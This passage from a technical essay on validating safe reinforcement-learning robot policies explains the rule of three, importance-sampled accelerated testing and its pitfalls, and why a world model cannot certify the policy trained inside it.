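Harm becomes rare only late in training, when a good policy may incur a cost of 1 or 2 per 1,000 steps, and by then the agent has already recorded many violations. These tasks do have some imbalance, and Latyshev and colleagues attribute slow learning of the cost components on the easiest goal task to the shortage of unsafe steps. A more relevant benchmark would contain so few hazards that an agent ignoring cost would hit one only once in several thousand steps.

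### The rule of three

Suppose the finished robot drives n independent steps without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, developers who observe 100,000 steps without a collision can claim only that the collision rate is below about 3 in 100,000 steps. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000,000, they need about 3 million collision-free steps, or 83 hours of driving. If one collision occurs during the test, they need about 4.7 million steps.

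SafeDreamer's standard evaluation is ten episodes of 1,000 steps each. A robot that collides once every 20,000 steps on average has a 61% chance of finishing it without a collision. An evaluation of this size can compare agents that often violate the limit, but it can't show that serious collisions are very rare.

The rule also assumes that steps are independent, but steps in the same warehouse share shelves, lighting and staff. Suppose the 100,000 clean steps come from 20 shifts, each with its own layout. Up to 14% of layouts could still contain a hazard that the robot would certainly hit. Driving more steps in the same 20 layouts would not lower that figure. The developers have to restart the count after an update that could change the robot's behaviour, because the old steps tested a different policy.

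### Accelerated testing

Developers can reach a conclusion sooner by making dangerous situations more common in a simulator and correcting for the change. If p(x) is the natural probability of test run x and q(x) is its probability in the modified simulator, an estimate of the collision rate from n runs is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, \mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ ends in a collision}\}.$$

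Suppose a worker steps into the aisle on 1 trip in 10,000, and the robot hits her in 1 of every 100 of those cases. The true collision rate is 1 in 1,000,000 trips. The simulator makes a worker step out on every other trip, so each trip with a worker in the aisle gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 simulated trips, the robot hits about 100 workers, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or 1 in 1,000,000. Ordinary testing would need about 100 million trips to record as many collisions.

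Frank and colleagues used this same correction for learning, and here it is applied to a finished policy. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies reinforcement learning to testing self-driving cars. The state-dependent probabilities of Corso and colleagues serve the same purpose.

Accelerated tests can still miss a hazard that the developers did not make more common. Suppose the robot also hits every kneeling person in its way, which happens on 1 trip in 1,000,000. The 20,000 test trips have at most a 2% chance of including such a trip. The estimated collision rate will therefore usually be half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

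The weights can also become extreme if the simulator changes the probabilities at many steps of a run. If each of 15 steps in a run that ends in a collision is half as likely under the modified probabilities as under the original ones, the run's weight is 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and that one run can dominate the estimate. Developers should check how much of the result comes from a few runs, and repeat the test with different modified probabilities.

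### Why the trained model cannot certify itself

The trained world model can simulate millions of trips, but tests run inside it can miss collisions that would happen in the real warehouse. If the model drops kneeling people from its rollouts, a million simulated trips will contain no collisions with them. The rule of three then puts the rate of such collisions below 3 in 1,000,000 in the simulated warehouse, but that bound doesn't apply to the real one. Importance sampling doesn't help, because reweighting trips can't create a collision that the model never simulates.

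Training searches the world model for behaviour with high reward and low predicted cost, so the behaviour the policy learns is more likely than average to exploit a mistake in the model. Testing the policy in the same model repeats the mistake, and a second world model may share it if it was trained on the same recordings.

A certificate must be based on outcomes from real driving, or from a simulator that developers have checked against real braking and contact, rather than on outcomes generated by the trained model. Developers can still use the world model to choose scenarios to test. They should add scenarios from accident reports and site inspections, including ones the model predicts are harmless, because its undetected misses will be among those. For deployments that cannot tolerate a single violation, Shmueli and Shperberg recommend a shield, a separate check that replaces any action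 it predicts will cause a violation. The shield also needs testing, since it can only block dangers that its safety model can detect.
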